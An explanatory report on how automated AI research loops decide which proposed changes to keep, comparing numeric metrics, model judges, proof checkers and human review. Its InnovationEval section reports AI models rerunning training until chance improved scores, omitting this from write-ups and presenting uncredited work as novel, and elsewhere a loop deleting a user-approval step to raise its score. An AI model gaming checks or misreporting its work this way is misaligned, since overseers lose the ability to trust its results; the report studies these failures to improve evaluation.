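# Numeric metrics, language-model judges and human review in deciding which AI-proposed changes to keep

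## How an automated research loop decides what to keep

An automated research loop is a program in which an AI agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) repeatedly proposes a change, submits it for evaluation, and keeps or discards it depending on the result. The change might be to the code that trains a model, a web page or the recipe for an experiment. Researchers have always worked roughly like this, but a single agent on one graphics processor (GPU) can now try about a hundred changes in a night. That is more than people are likely to read, so something else has to decide which to keep.

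The agent starts from the incumbent, the best version the loop has accepted so far, and makes a candidate, usually by changing one thing. An evaluator assesses the candidate, and an acceptance rule converts that assessment into a decision to accept or reject it. If the candidate is accepted, it becomes the new incumbent and the next proposal builds on it. Otherwise, the loop restores the old version and the agent tries something else. If the loop accepts a candidate that is no better than the incumbent (a false acceptance), every later proposal inherits the mistake.

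The evaluator can be a fixed procedure, a model or a person. A mechanical metric is a score that a fixed procedure computes without anyone exercising judgement at the time. Simon Willison (2026) describes an example from ordinary software. Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, wanted to speed up Liquid, the company's open-source template engine (code that fills in the blanks in a web page). He gave an agent a script that ran the existing tests and reported benchmark scores, and the changes the loop produced made Liquid 53% faster at parsing and rendering.

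A model judge is a language model that scores, compares or approves candidates. Automated code review is one example. Latent Space's *Autoresearch* (2026) describes Anthropic's version, in which several agents examine a proposed code change in parallel, look for faults, verify what they find and rank it by severity. By Anthropic's own figures, the share of its code changes that drew meaningful comments rose from 16% to 54%.

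In nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open-source project for training small language models cheaply, people make the final decision about which changes to keep. Contributors compete to cut the training time, and a change must beat the record to be eligible. The maintainers then weigh the gain against whether the code is "gnarly", bloated or too esoteric, according to nanochat's *Leaderboard*.

That second step exists because the maintainers want code that trains good small models cheaply and that people can still read, which a fast time alone doesn't guarantee. Such code is their intended goal, meaning what the people running the loop want, whether or not anyone can measure it. Training time is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that goal. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises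 it. Reward hacking is a particular case of this, in which the score goes up without a matching gain in the intended goal. It doesn't require any intent to cheat. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, recalled an experiment in which an algorithm designed circuits on a reconfigurable chip. The winning design exploited electrical defects in the one chip on the bench, and the researchers could not make it work on another chip of the same model.

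### Karpathy's autoresearch

Most discussion of these loops now starts from Karpathy's *autoresearch*, a small program released in March 2026. In it, an agent spends the night trying to improve the training of a small language model. The program has three main files.

The first file, prepare.py, downloads the data, builds the vocabulary and contains the code that computes the score. The agent must not edit it, because an agent that could change the scoring code could improve its score without improving the model. The second, train.py, holds the model, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model's weights) and the training loop, in about 630 lines. The agent may change anything in it. The third, program.md, is a page of instructions in plain English and the only file the human edits. Karpathy describes the human's job as programming this page instead of the Python. The protection for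 prepare.py is weak, because the rule against editing it is only an instruction and Karpathy suggests running the agent with its permission checks turned off.

In each cycle, the agent edits train.py, and the program trains a new model for exactly five minutes of clock time, not counting start-up. The program then measures the model's error on validation text, which the model did not train on. If the error is lower than the last kept version's, the agent keeps the edit as a commit (a saved version) on its own branch of the code. Otherwise it reverts the edit and tries another. The rule requires no minimum improvement, so the agent can keep an edit that scored better only by chance. Autoresearch once kept a change of random seed as an improvement this way.

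Karpathy gives two reasons for fixing the training time at five minutes. Candidates stay comparable whatever the agent changes, such as the model's size or the amount of text per step, and the loop finds the best model for the machine it runs on. The fixed time also makes the schedule predictable, at about twelve experiments an hour. The drawback is that results from different machines aren't comparable, because a faster GPU does more training in five minutes.

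The five-minute limit also affects which changes are kept. A change can lower the error because the model learns more from each step or because it fits more steps into five minutes. *AutoScientists* (2026), which set a team of agents on the same task, sorted its accepted changes by these two effects. The last one traded model size for training steps by removing one of the model's eight layers, which cut its parameters by 8% and allowed 14.4% more steps. This helps if the goal is the best model after five minutes, but it may not help a model that trains for days. A commenter on Hacker News objected that an edit might speed up the first five minutes and leave the model stuck at a worse level later. Another replied that one can fit curves to the early results and extrapolate, or periodically revive discarded candidates and run them for longer, but autoresearch as released does neither.

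Karpathy had been running much the same loop by hand. The *nanochat* documentation describes making a change, training a 12-layer model for about five minutes, and checking whether the change helped. The manual version involved watching several graphs, including error plotted against steps, time and computation, a separate test of ability, memory use and hardware speed. Autoresearch reduces this to "One GPU, one file, one metric."

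### Bits per byte

The one metric is validation bits per byte, or val_bpb, and lower is better. It measures how badly the model predicts text.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty for a position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next. Certainty in the right token costs nothing, a probability of one half costs 0.69, and a probability of one in a thousand costs 6.9. The unit is the nat, and the sum of these penalties over the whole validation text is the total cross-entropy. Dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts nats to bits. Dividing again by the length of the text in bytes, where an ordinary English letter takes up one byte, gives the score. In nanochat's scoring code, *loss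 eval*, the calculation is:

$$\text{bpb} = \frac{\text{total cross-entropy in nats}}{\ln 2 \times \text{number of bytes}}$$

Dividing by bytes makes scores comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. For a passage of 1,000 bytes, a model with a large vocabulary might use 250 tokens, with an average loss of 2.77 nats per token, while a model with a small vocabulary might use 500 tokens, with an average loss of 1.39 nats. The second model looks twice as good per token, but both have a total loss of 693 nats, or 1.0 bits per byte. Taylor and McCoy point out in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* that differences in tokenization systematically distort comparisons of perplexity, an older measure based on the average loss per token. In autoresearch, the vocabulary is fixed because prepare.py builds it. Dividing by bytes starts to matter when someone adapts the program, for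 instance by shrinking the vocabulary from 8,192 entries to as few as 256, as Karpathy suggests for people working on laptops.

Bits-per-byte scores are comparable only when they are measured on the same text, because some text is easier to predict. When nanochat switched to a new training dataset in March 2026, its validation score dropped from about 0.746 to 0.719. The scores before and after the switch are not comparable, according to nanochat's notes, which also describe bits per byte as a "great, smooth metric" that is less noisy than the project's test of ability, as long as the text stays the same. A research loop needs a metric with little noise because it has to compare hundreds of nearly identical models.

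### What the loop found

In one overnight session, the agent lowered val_bpb from 0.9979 to 0.9697, a drop of 2.8%. VentureBeat's *Andrej Karpathy's new open source autoresearch lets you run hundreds of AI...* reports that the session included 126 experiments. When a user asked Karpathy whether anyone would notice the drop, he replied that the loop optimises performance for a given amount of computing, and that by this standard the gains are "real and substantial". That is a fair answer about the proxy metric, but it doesn't establish whether the model writes better text.

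A longer run offers better evidence. Karpathy ran a private version of the program on a 12-layer model for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Karpathy then applied those changes to a 24-layer model and entered it on nanochat's leaderboard, which ranks entries by "time to GPT-2". This is how long eight high-end GPUs need to train a model that outscores GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of 22 tests called CORE. The record fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%.

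The loop had never optimised that quantity. It had worked on prediction error in a small model, but the gain carried over to tests of ability on a model with twice as many layers, trained for nearly two hours. This partly answers the worry about five-minute runs, at least for these 20 changes. According to nanochat's notes, the launch command was the same as for the previous record except that the new model trained on about 8% less text per parameter, so most of the saving came from a better recipe needing less data. Karpathy himself decided how far to cut the data, using two metrics. The CORE score averaged 0.2690 over five runs, well above the required 0.2565, but he stopped there because the validation error was only just better than the old record's (0.71808 against 0.71854).

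Most candidates fail. Tan's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reproduces the launch chart, which shows 15 improvements from 83 experiments, and reports a further run on the full nanochat code that kept 29 of 276 changes. *AutoScientists* accepted eight of its 75 attempts, including the unmodified starting point, and went from 0.99476 to 0.97769. The success rate ranges from 18% in the launch chart to about 3% in the 700-change run. One would expect the rate to fall as the starting recipe improves, but these runs differ in too many ways to be strong evidence of that. On a desktop Mac, one user saw 26 of 35 experiments fail or crash, according to VentureBeat.

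### Earlier loops

Machine-learning engineers have long used a similar automated search to choose hyperparameters, the settings a person fixes before training, such as the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step). The program tries a combination, reads the score and picks the next combination, either at random or, in Bayesian optimisation, with a statistical model of which settings look promising. Neural architecture search extends the idea to the layout of the network. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports the complaint that Karpathy had rediscovered part of this older field, known as AutoML. Karpathy replied that the old architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", since a language model can write arbitrary code and learn from its earlier experiments.

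Critics of the early sessions have a point, because most of the kept changes on the launch chart adjust a number, such as halving the batch size, raising the learning rate or lengthening the cool-down. One commenter on Hacker News argued that Bayesian optimisation would have found the vast majority of them much faster. Karpathy conceded in the same discussion that, without more specific instructions, the agent drifts towards something like hyperparameter tuning. For a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in a related project, and it proposed new components for the network as well as new settings. Some of them helped, and the record went from 1.80 hours to 1.65. A search over a fixed list of settings could not have proposed the new components, because they were not on the list.

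Language models were already part of such loops by 2023, when Google DeepMind's FunSearch had a model write short programs for mathematical problems and kept the high-scoring ones to use in the next prompt. AlphaEvolve (2025) extended the method to larger bodies of code. Both need an automatic evaluator. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, cites AlphaEvolve's faster GPU code and autoresearch's gains as evidence that agents can speed up AI research. Tree-search agents such as AIDE keep many earlier candidates and can return to any of them. Autoresearch builds only on its latest winning candidate, so it can miss two changes that help only when combined. Running several candidates at once is another remedy for this. A write-up discussed on Hacker News describes running autoresearch on 16 GPUs, enough to try a dozen changes in one five-minute round. This setup reached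 the single-GPU result in an eighth of the time but, as a reader pointed out, used twice as much GPU time.

*The Station* (2025), which describes a shared environment where agents choose their own lines of work, compares earlier systems to a "rigid factory pipeline" that picks a baseline, asks for one improvement, scores it against a fixed metric and stops. It objects that this narrows what the agents will explore. Karpathy draws nearly the opposite lesson, that an agent swarm can work on "any metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate", as Kahn quotes it. That condition covers only how efficiently the metric can be evaluated, and leaves whoever writes the metric to judge whether it is the right one.

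## Deciding whether a number can do the judging

Letting a mechanical metric decide which candidates to keep has five advantages. It uses few resources, runs quickly, gives repeatable results, provides a clear rule for reverting changes, and is hard to sway with persuasive write-ups. Each advantage holds only under certain conditions, and someone planning a research loop can usually tell in advance whether the task meets them.

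### The case for a number

Once a scoring script exists, each decision takes only the computing time needed to run it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applied AlphaEvolve to many mathematical problems, gives every evaluation a fixed time limit, so total evaluation time rises in proportion to the number of calls to the language model, which makes it easy to plan a long run. Fast scoring often depends on choosing a proxy that is quick to compute, though. Autoresearch gets its score from five minutes on one GPU, while nanochat's "time to GPT-2" takes eight GPUs nearly two hours. At that rate, 700 candidates would occupy the machine for more than seven weeks.

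Speed matters because each proposal builds on the current incumbent, so the loop can't continue until it gets a decision on the last one. A script can return a score at any hour, but it can't measure results that don't exist yet. Some goals, such as code that programmers can still maintain a year later, take months to assess. A team with a goal like that has to find an early proxy or wait.

A score is repeatable if the same candidate gets the same score each time, which lets people compare candidates from different weeks. AlphaEvolve's evaluators are deterministic code, so their scores are repeatable. A score from a training run is only approximately repeatable, because changing the seed changes the result. Even a perfectly repeatable score can be wrong in the same way every time. In July 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks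 were broken. Averaging over more runs doesn't fix a broken task. Willison, who quotes the audit, points out that OpenAI had a motive for publishing it, since its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 64.6% on that benchmark against 80% for Anthropic's Fable 5.

The rule for reverting is clear once everyone agrees on the score, but people can still disagree about how to produce it. METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is roughly the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. The estimate depended heavily on how METR detected and treated certain results. According to Research & Development World, discarding them removed the data for several of the longer tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of its figures a robust measurement. A loop that kept any change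 that raised the number would have accepted or rejected the model based on how METR's staff chose to treat those results.

The last advantage is that a script runs the candidate and ignores the agent's description of it, so a well-written description doesn't raise the score. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) explains that FunSearch pairs its language model with a systematic evaluator because such models make plausible but incorrect statements. The agent can still exploit the input that the script does use. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, describes "meaningless progress", in which a candidate program gets a high score by returning an unexpected type of value that triggers a bug in the scoring function.

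### When improvements are rare

A cheap and fast evaluator is still useless if it makes too many mistakes, and how many is too many depends on how rare real improvements are. As a hypothetical example, with a success rate close to that of Karpathy's two-day run, suppose an agent proposes 700 changes, of which 21 (3%) are real improvements. An evaluator that accepts 80% of the good changes and rejects 80% of the bad ones keeps about 17 of the 21 good changes and 136 of the 679 bad ones, so only 11% of the changes it keeps are real improvements.

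In general, let *p* be the share of proposals that are real improvements, *s* the share of those that the evaluator accepts, and *f* the share of the others that it accepts by mistake. Then:

$$\text{share of kept changes that are real} = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

| Evaluator | Good changes kept (of 21) | Bad changes kept (of 679) | Share of kept changes that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 80% of good, rejects 80% of bad | 17 | 136 | 11% |
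| Accepts 100% of good, rejects 80% of bad | 21 | 136 | 13% |
| Accepts 80% of good, rejects 99% of bad | 17 | 7 | 71% |
| Accepts 95% of good, rejects 99% of bad | 20 | 7 | 75% |

Nearly all the benefit comes from rejecting more of the bad changes. Finding every good change raises the share of kept changes that are real improvements from 11% to only 13%, because the loop still keeps the 136 bad ones. As a rule of thumb, if the false-acceptance rate equals the share of proposals that are real improvements, about half of what the loop keeps will be real. For the share of kept changes that are real to reach 90% in this example, an evaluator that accepts 95% of good changes could accept only about one bad change in 300.

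Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The first evaluator in the table is right 80% of the time, but when only 3% of proposals help, one that rejected every proposal would be right 97% of the time and never improve anything. An evaluator that is good enough at the start of a run may also become inadequate later. If 18% of proposals are real improvements, as in autoresearch's launch chart (taking its kept changes at face value), 47% of the changes the 80% evaluator accepts are real. That share drops to 11% once the easy improvements have gone and only 3% of proposals help.

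The arithmetic treats all bad changes alike, although many of them only clutter the code. It also applies to every kind of evaluator. A noisy benchmark that accepts a fifth of bad changes is no better than a model judge or a hurried reviewer with the same error rate, so the case for using a number depends on whether it is more precise than the alternatives for the task.

### Ranking evaluators by reliability

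*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on AI systems that improve themselves or their own outputs, and ranks their evaluators from most to least reliable. Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, come first because they are sound by construction, so a loop can run against one indefinitely without accepting a false improvement. Execution feedback from tests, compilers and benchmarks comes second. It is reliable but incomplete, since a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Autoresearch's validation error is a form of execution feedback.

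Learned judges, which include model judges and reward models (models trained to score outputs), are less reliable than execution feedback. Their competence limits them, and a loop can learn to exploit their errors. The least reliable evaluators are the model's own signals, such as its confidence or how often its repeated answers agree. These signals need the fewest resources and apply to the widest range of tasks, since almost any answer can be given a confidence score while few can be formally proved.

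The survey finds that researchers have demonstrated stronger self-improvement with more reliable evaluators. Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern and "not a measured law". They are right to be cautious, because they had no common scale for comparing how strong the improvement was in different fields, and 74% of the papers dated from 2026, so few had had time to attract much scrutiny. Improvement is also easiest to demonstrate where a reliable evaluator exists, so the pattern could partly reflect what researchers can show.

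The bottom of the ordering has some experimental support. In the Mirror Loop study, as the survey describes it, models from three providers criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds on four kinds of task. Without outside feedback, the amount of informational change fell by 55% over the rounds, and the models mostly reworded their answers. A single verification step in the third round restored progress. This suggests that even a little outside checking helps, but it doesn't establish how the higher levels compare with each other.

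The ordering also takes the goal as given. Chen and colleagues warn of "frame lock-in", in which a loop with an accurate evaluator keeps optimising something that is no longer worth optimising. A more reliable evaluator does not prevent this, because the loop's measurements are already correct.

### What FunSearch and AlphaEvolve need from an evaluator

FunSearch's best-known problem concerns cap sets. In a grid with many dimensions and three positions along each, a cap set is a collection of points with no three on a line. Mathematicians want to know how large one can be. FunSearch has a language model write programs that build such sets. *Materials science in the era of large language models* describes the evaluator as a small program that checks whether the set is valid and how large it is. Finding a large cap set is very hard, but a computer can check one quickly by going through the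 trios of points. Mechanical metrics work best for tasks that are much harder to solve than to check, because the evaluator can be both fast and strict.

AlphaEvolve takes instructions, a starting program and an evaluator from its user. The evaluator has to be deterministic code that runs each candidate within a time limit and returns a number. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* mostly used search mode, in which the agent writes a procedure for finding a mathematical object rather than the object itself. The evaluator runs the procedure for a fixed time and scores the best object it finds. One compute-heavy call to the language model can then direct many search steps that each take little compute.

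A single number often isn't enough, because a fast program that gives wrong answers is worthless. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to speed up code that computes on data without decrypting it. The system compiled and scored each candidate program, then returned only the fastest correct ones to the pool used to generate later candidates, so no gain in speed could make up for a wrong answer. AlphaEvolve can also preserve variety in the pool, for instance by keeping programs of different lengths or complexity.

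These requirements rule out a lot of science. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) limits the science open to such systems to domains that have evaluators. Algorithms, proofs, code, compiler optimisation and benchmarks qualify. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* observes that people may not know what they want from an experiment until they see its first results. Even in domains that qualify, then, the first version of an evaluator may measure something its author no longer cares about.

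### Proof checkers

Proof checkers are an extreme case of a mechanical metric. In Lean, the most widely discussed proof checker in 2026, a person or an AI writes a mathematical statement and its proof as computer code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules. The score is pass or fail, with no noise, and a persuasive explanation can't change it. In 2026, AI systems produced more Lean proofs than any group of referees could have read. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, included a Lean proof. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines.

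Even the kernel can have bugs, and agents are good at finding them. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about a simple arithmetic procedure, and Lean accepted it even though it was invalid. The proof exploited a missing check in the kernel, and an unrelated bug let it pass a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). De Moura, Lean's creator, reports that his team pushed a fix within an hour of the report that isolated the fault. By October, a single command could recheck a proof with four additional kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The AI model Claude wrote one of them, under heavy human supervision, along with a proof that the kernel is consistent. An invalid proof would now have to exploit flaws in several programs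 at once, so false acceptances should be very rare.

The statement being proved may still be the wrong one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This error is harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because Lean will accept its proof.

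Something similar happened with the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 290 came with Lean code, and in about 38 of those the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the main theorem, but someone who saw only that the code had passed could easily have assumed so. Reading the formal statement is sometimes a large job. The Xena blog reports that the statement of one theorem, a classification of the building blocks of finite symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them.

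Running the checker can also require a powerful computer. Anthropic asked the same author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the author's machine ran out of memory. Compiling the code required a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that this happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. An AI translating a written proof into Lean succeeds when the code compiles without gaps or extra assumptions, and it can get there by changing the argument. The theorem still holds if its formal statement is right, because the Lean proof stands by itself. But the difference matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written proof, because Lean has not checked the argument they are reading.

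OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists shows how much people must still check when a computer verifies a proof. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and the proof establishes that it is mathematically well defined. A committee of five physicists and mathematicians reviewed the version written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In early November, they were checking that its definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in their November 25 statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that a computer settles whether the proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests,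 which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, which Lean does not check.

A correct proof is no longer enough by itself to get a paper into STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. STOC changed its rules for 2027 because AI tools had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers, which the organisers post publicly under the authors' names. Each paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work, and reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Reviewers may use language models to "support, not replace, their judgment". The organisers describe the rules as experiments. Despite the cap, the public list of submissions has 1,665 papers, against about 800 in each of the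 previous two years.

### InnovationEval

In machine-learning research, a score can help decide whether to keep a change, but it is seldom enough on its own. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested this in October 2026 with InnovationEval, which measures whether an agent can invent a training method as good as a recent human one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) gives the full results, and Owen and Bye (2026) summarise them under the same title.

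The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It is a form of post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. The researchers chose a paper that neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen. They gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. Each model had to come up with the ideas, write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results. The researchers then calculated each model's improvement over the existing method as a share of SDPO's.

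On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and some of the gain came from things the task did not allow. When the researchers compared scores after similar amounts of clock time and counted only the legitimate part, Sol achieved only 15% of SDPO's gain. Even that seemed to come from copying earlier methods Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve on the existing one.

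Both models claimed more than this. When they got stuck, they reran almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. This works because an evaluator that wrongly accepts a useless change 1% of the time will accept it at least once in 20 independent attempts about 18% of the time. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). In its write-up, it mentioned them in passing and only for some metrics, while Sol did not mention them in its write-up at all. Both models also described their methods in detail, although the methods did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them.

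A score could expose some of these claims, since someone could test the method again under equal conditions and see that the gain was small or absent. But people had to read the transcripts to discover the reruns, and then decide that the reruns did not count and that clock time was the fair basis for comparison. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of such an agent's research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of automating it.

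Novelty was even harder to score. While Epoch AI was finishing the study, developers released newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by building on a partial reimplementation of SDPO, which it did not credit. A loop that kept whatever scored best would have kept Astra's entry, even though the task was to invent something. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several bad results, and presented a change that contributed little to its score as its main novelty. Even the models that had memorised the paper or were given its full text did not match the original result.

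The study covers one human method and a handful of models. The human method, SDPO, is a hard comparison because it is a published success, and a typical human researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might not have found anything as good. Still, other evidence points in the same direction. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors graded the output and found no substantial progress on the questions. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that the two models at the top of Epoch AI's numerical index of capabilities still fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

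### Three questions to ask about a task

Someone deciding whether to judge changes by a numeric metric can start by asking whether a script can score the task using few resources. There must be enough resources to score every candidate enough times to bring the false-acceptance rate well below the share of proposals that are real improvements. If there aren't, the options are to use a proxy that takes fewer resources or to test fewer candidates.

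It also matters whether the score covers everything important. One way to check is to list the reasons people would reject a candidate that scored well. For encryption code, the main reason is a wrong answer, which a correctness gate can catch. For nanochat, it is code that nobody wants to read, and the maintainers still judge that themselves. For an invented training method, the reasons include borrowed ideas and repeated runs, and InnovationEval needed people to find both.

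The final question is whether the people who have to use the result would be happy with the best score an agent could reach by any means available to it. Few people would object to the largest valid cap set, but many would object to the lowest possible validation error, because a model could reach it by memorising the validation text. Lütke's Liquid experiment is in between, because the fastest template engine that passes all the existing tests is what Shopify wants only if the tests cover the templates its customers use. If they don't, the team can still use the score to discard slow candidates, but someone has to examine the fast ones before keeping them.

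## Turning the goal into a score

Anyone who judges candidates by a numeric score has to write the script that computes it. They must choose what to measure, which examples to measure it on, and how much time or computing power each candidate gets. If there are several aims, the script must either combine them into one score or treat some of them as limits that every candidate has to meet.

### What to measure, and on which examples

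Even a simple goal can be scored in more than one way. In *Autoresearch, Claude and Constrained Optimization*, Smith (2026) had a coding agent write a file-compression program and improve it over ten rounds. The goal was smaller files, and the test set mixed video, audio, text and random data, with the largest file at about 150 MB. Smith considered averaging the files' individual compression percentages, but scored each version by dividing the total compressed size by the total original size.

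These two scores can disagree. Suppose the test set is one 150 MB video and ten text files of 1 MB each. The incumbent compresses the video to 120 MB and each text file to 0.4 MB, for a total of 124 MB. A candidate compresses the video to 117 MB and each text file to 0.6 MB, for a total of 123 MB. The candidate wins on total size, even though each compressed text file is 50% larger. It loses badly on the average, because files now shrink to an average of 62% of their original size instead of 44%. The total suits someone who pays for storage, but someone who mostly sends small files is better served by the average.

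The choice of examples matters just as much. Langfuse's *We Used Autoresearch on Our AI Skill* (2026) describes running the loop on a "skill", a document of instructions for an AI agent. This skill tells an agent how to move the prompts in a customer's code into Langfuse's system. One agent kept rewriting the document, and a script scored how well another agent followed it on six small codebases. After 14 experiments, the score rose from 0.35 to 0.824.

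Some of the changes were good. The agent added a step that makes a complete list of prompts before editing anything, and results on the largest codebase went from erratic to consistently high. But it also deleted the sections on reusing shared text and on linking prompts to activity logs. Customers need both features, but none of the six codebases used them, so deleting the sections didn't lower the score.

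The largest gain came from a flaw in the test set-up. The original skill had the agent show its plan to the user and wait for approval. The test had no user, so the agent never got past planning and scored zero for correctness on the first three codebases. Once the loop deleted the approval step, all three got full marks. But the change made the skill worse for real customers, who probably want to see the plan before an agent edits their code. A stand-in user who approved every plan would have removed the incentive to delete the approval step. Langfuse kept only the changes its staff judged useful.

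### What a fixed budget favours

Every candidate needs the same limit on time or computing, since otherwise an agent could win just by training for longer. The kind of limit affects which candidate wins, because a larger, slower model completes fewer training steps in a fixed time but isn't penalized for its slowness when the number of steps is fixed. Another option is to fix the quality and measure how long each candidate takes to reach it, as nanochat's leaderboard does, but then a poor candidate may run for a very long time.

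Autoresearch's five-minute limit favours changes that lower the error early, as the commenter on Hacker News objected. A version that reaches an error of 1.00 after five minutes and levels off at 0.95 would beat one that is at 1.02 after five minutes but would reach 0.90 within an hour. The limit excludes start-up and compilation, so a change can move work into compilation without hurting its score. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), which uses a similar loop to develop medical models, limits this by stopping any run that exceeds its time budget by more than ten minutes.

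The winner also depends on the hardware, because a large model may need a fast GPU to get enough training in five minutes. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, a tutorial, reports that a version of the program for Apple computers found settings on a Mac Mini that did not carry over cleanly to machines with Apple's faster Max chips.

People who want a larger model can use short runs to sort candidates and longer runs to confirm the winners. Karpathy's plan, as Fortune (2026) quotes it, is to tune small models and "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". For example, he carried 20 changes over to a 24-layer model. Longer runs can reject false winners, but they can't recover changes whose benefits appear late in training, because the short runs have already discarded them.

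### Weighted sums and hard limits

Langfuse combined three aims in a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = 0.5 \times \text{correctness} + 0.3 \times \text{completeness} + 0.2 \times \text{efficiency}$$

Automatic checks of the edited code measured correctness, completeness was the share of prompts the agent moved, and efficiency was higher when the agent finished in fewer turns. A sum like this fixes how large a gain in one aim offsets a loss in another. With these weights, a 2.5-point gain in efficiency offsets a one-point loss in correctness, even if no one would accept that trade.

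The scores below are invented, but the weights are Langfuse's. The last column applies a different rule, which rejects any candidate with correctness below the incumbent's 0.90 and picks the one with the highest sum from the rest.

| Version | Correctness | Completeness | Efficiency | Weighted sum | With the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.760 | – |
| Candidate that skips checks | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.825 | Rejected |
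| Candidate that avoids repeated work | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.800 | Wins |

The first candidate loses 15 points of correctness, which lowers its score by 0.075, and gains 70 points of efficiency, which raises it by 0.14. It scores higher than both other candidates under the sum, but the limit rules it out however fast it is.

Raising the weight on correctness in a weighted sum would only change how much the other terms must improve to offset a loss in correctness. Weights can also mislead, because a term that varies widely, such as one for a rare event, can dominate the sum even if its weight is small.

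Limits are common when one aim clearly must not be sacrificed for another. Smith's compression program had to restore every file exactly, and compression and decompression could each take at most 300 seconds. The agents in *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) made scientific software faster, but their changes had to pass tests that its answers were still correct.

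A limit prevents only the problems it tests for. An engineer at Shopify ran a loop to reduce the 19.1 seconds it took to build the company's library of interface components. The agent found real waste, including a step that processed all 580 component files when only 105 needed it. But it also sometimes sped up the build by removing a lot of files, which made the result unacceptable. The engineer rejected those changes by hand and kept a build that was 65% faster. A check that the finished library still contained every component could have rejected them automatically.

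Langfuse's loop made a similar but less visible trade. To save turns, it dropped a rule that the agent should read the current documentation before writing code. Correctness did not suffer in the test because the instructions were still up to date, but the skill will go wrong without warning when Langfuse changes its software. A limit requiring the agent to open the documentation would have caught this problem, but a limit on correctness would not.

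Limits have drawbacks too. A candidate that narrowly misses a limit is rejected however much it gains elsewhere, and a noisy measurement can make a good candidate fail. Small permitted losses can also add up. If each candidate may be 1% worse than the last accepted version on some measure, 20 accepted changes that each use the full allowance leave 82% of the original level. Comparing every candidate with the original version prevents this. *SoL-Pi* (2026), a loop that looks for more efficient ways to run AI agents, fixes its measures of ability and the tolerated losses before the search begins, and keeps them out of the optimising agent's control.

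Combining two aims in a weighted sum makes sense when people would trade one for the other and can defend the rate. If they would reject a candidate that does badly on one aim however much it gains on the other, that aim should be a limit.

### Amazon's book recommendations

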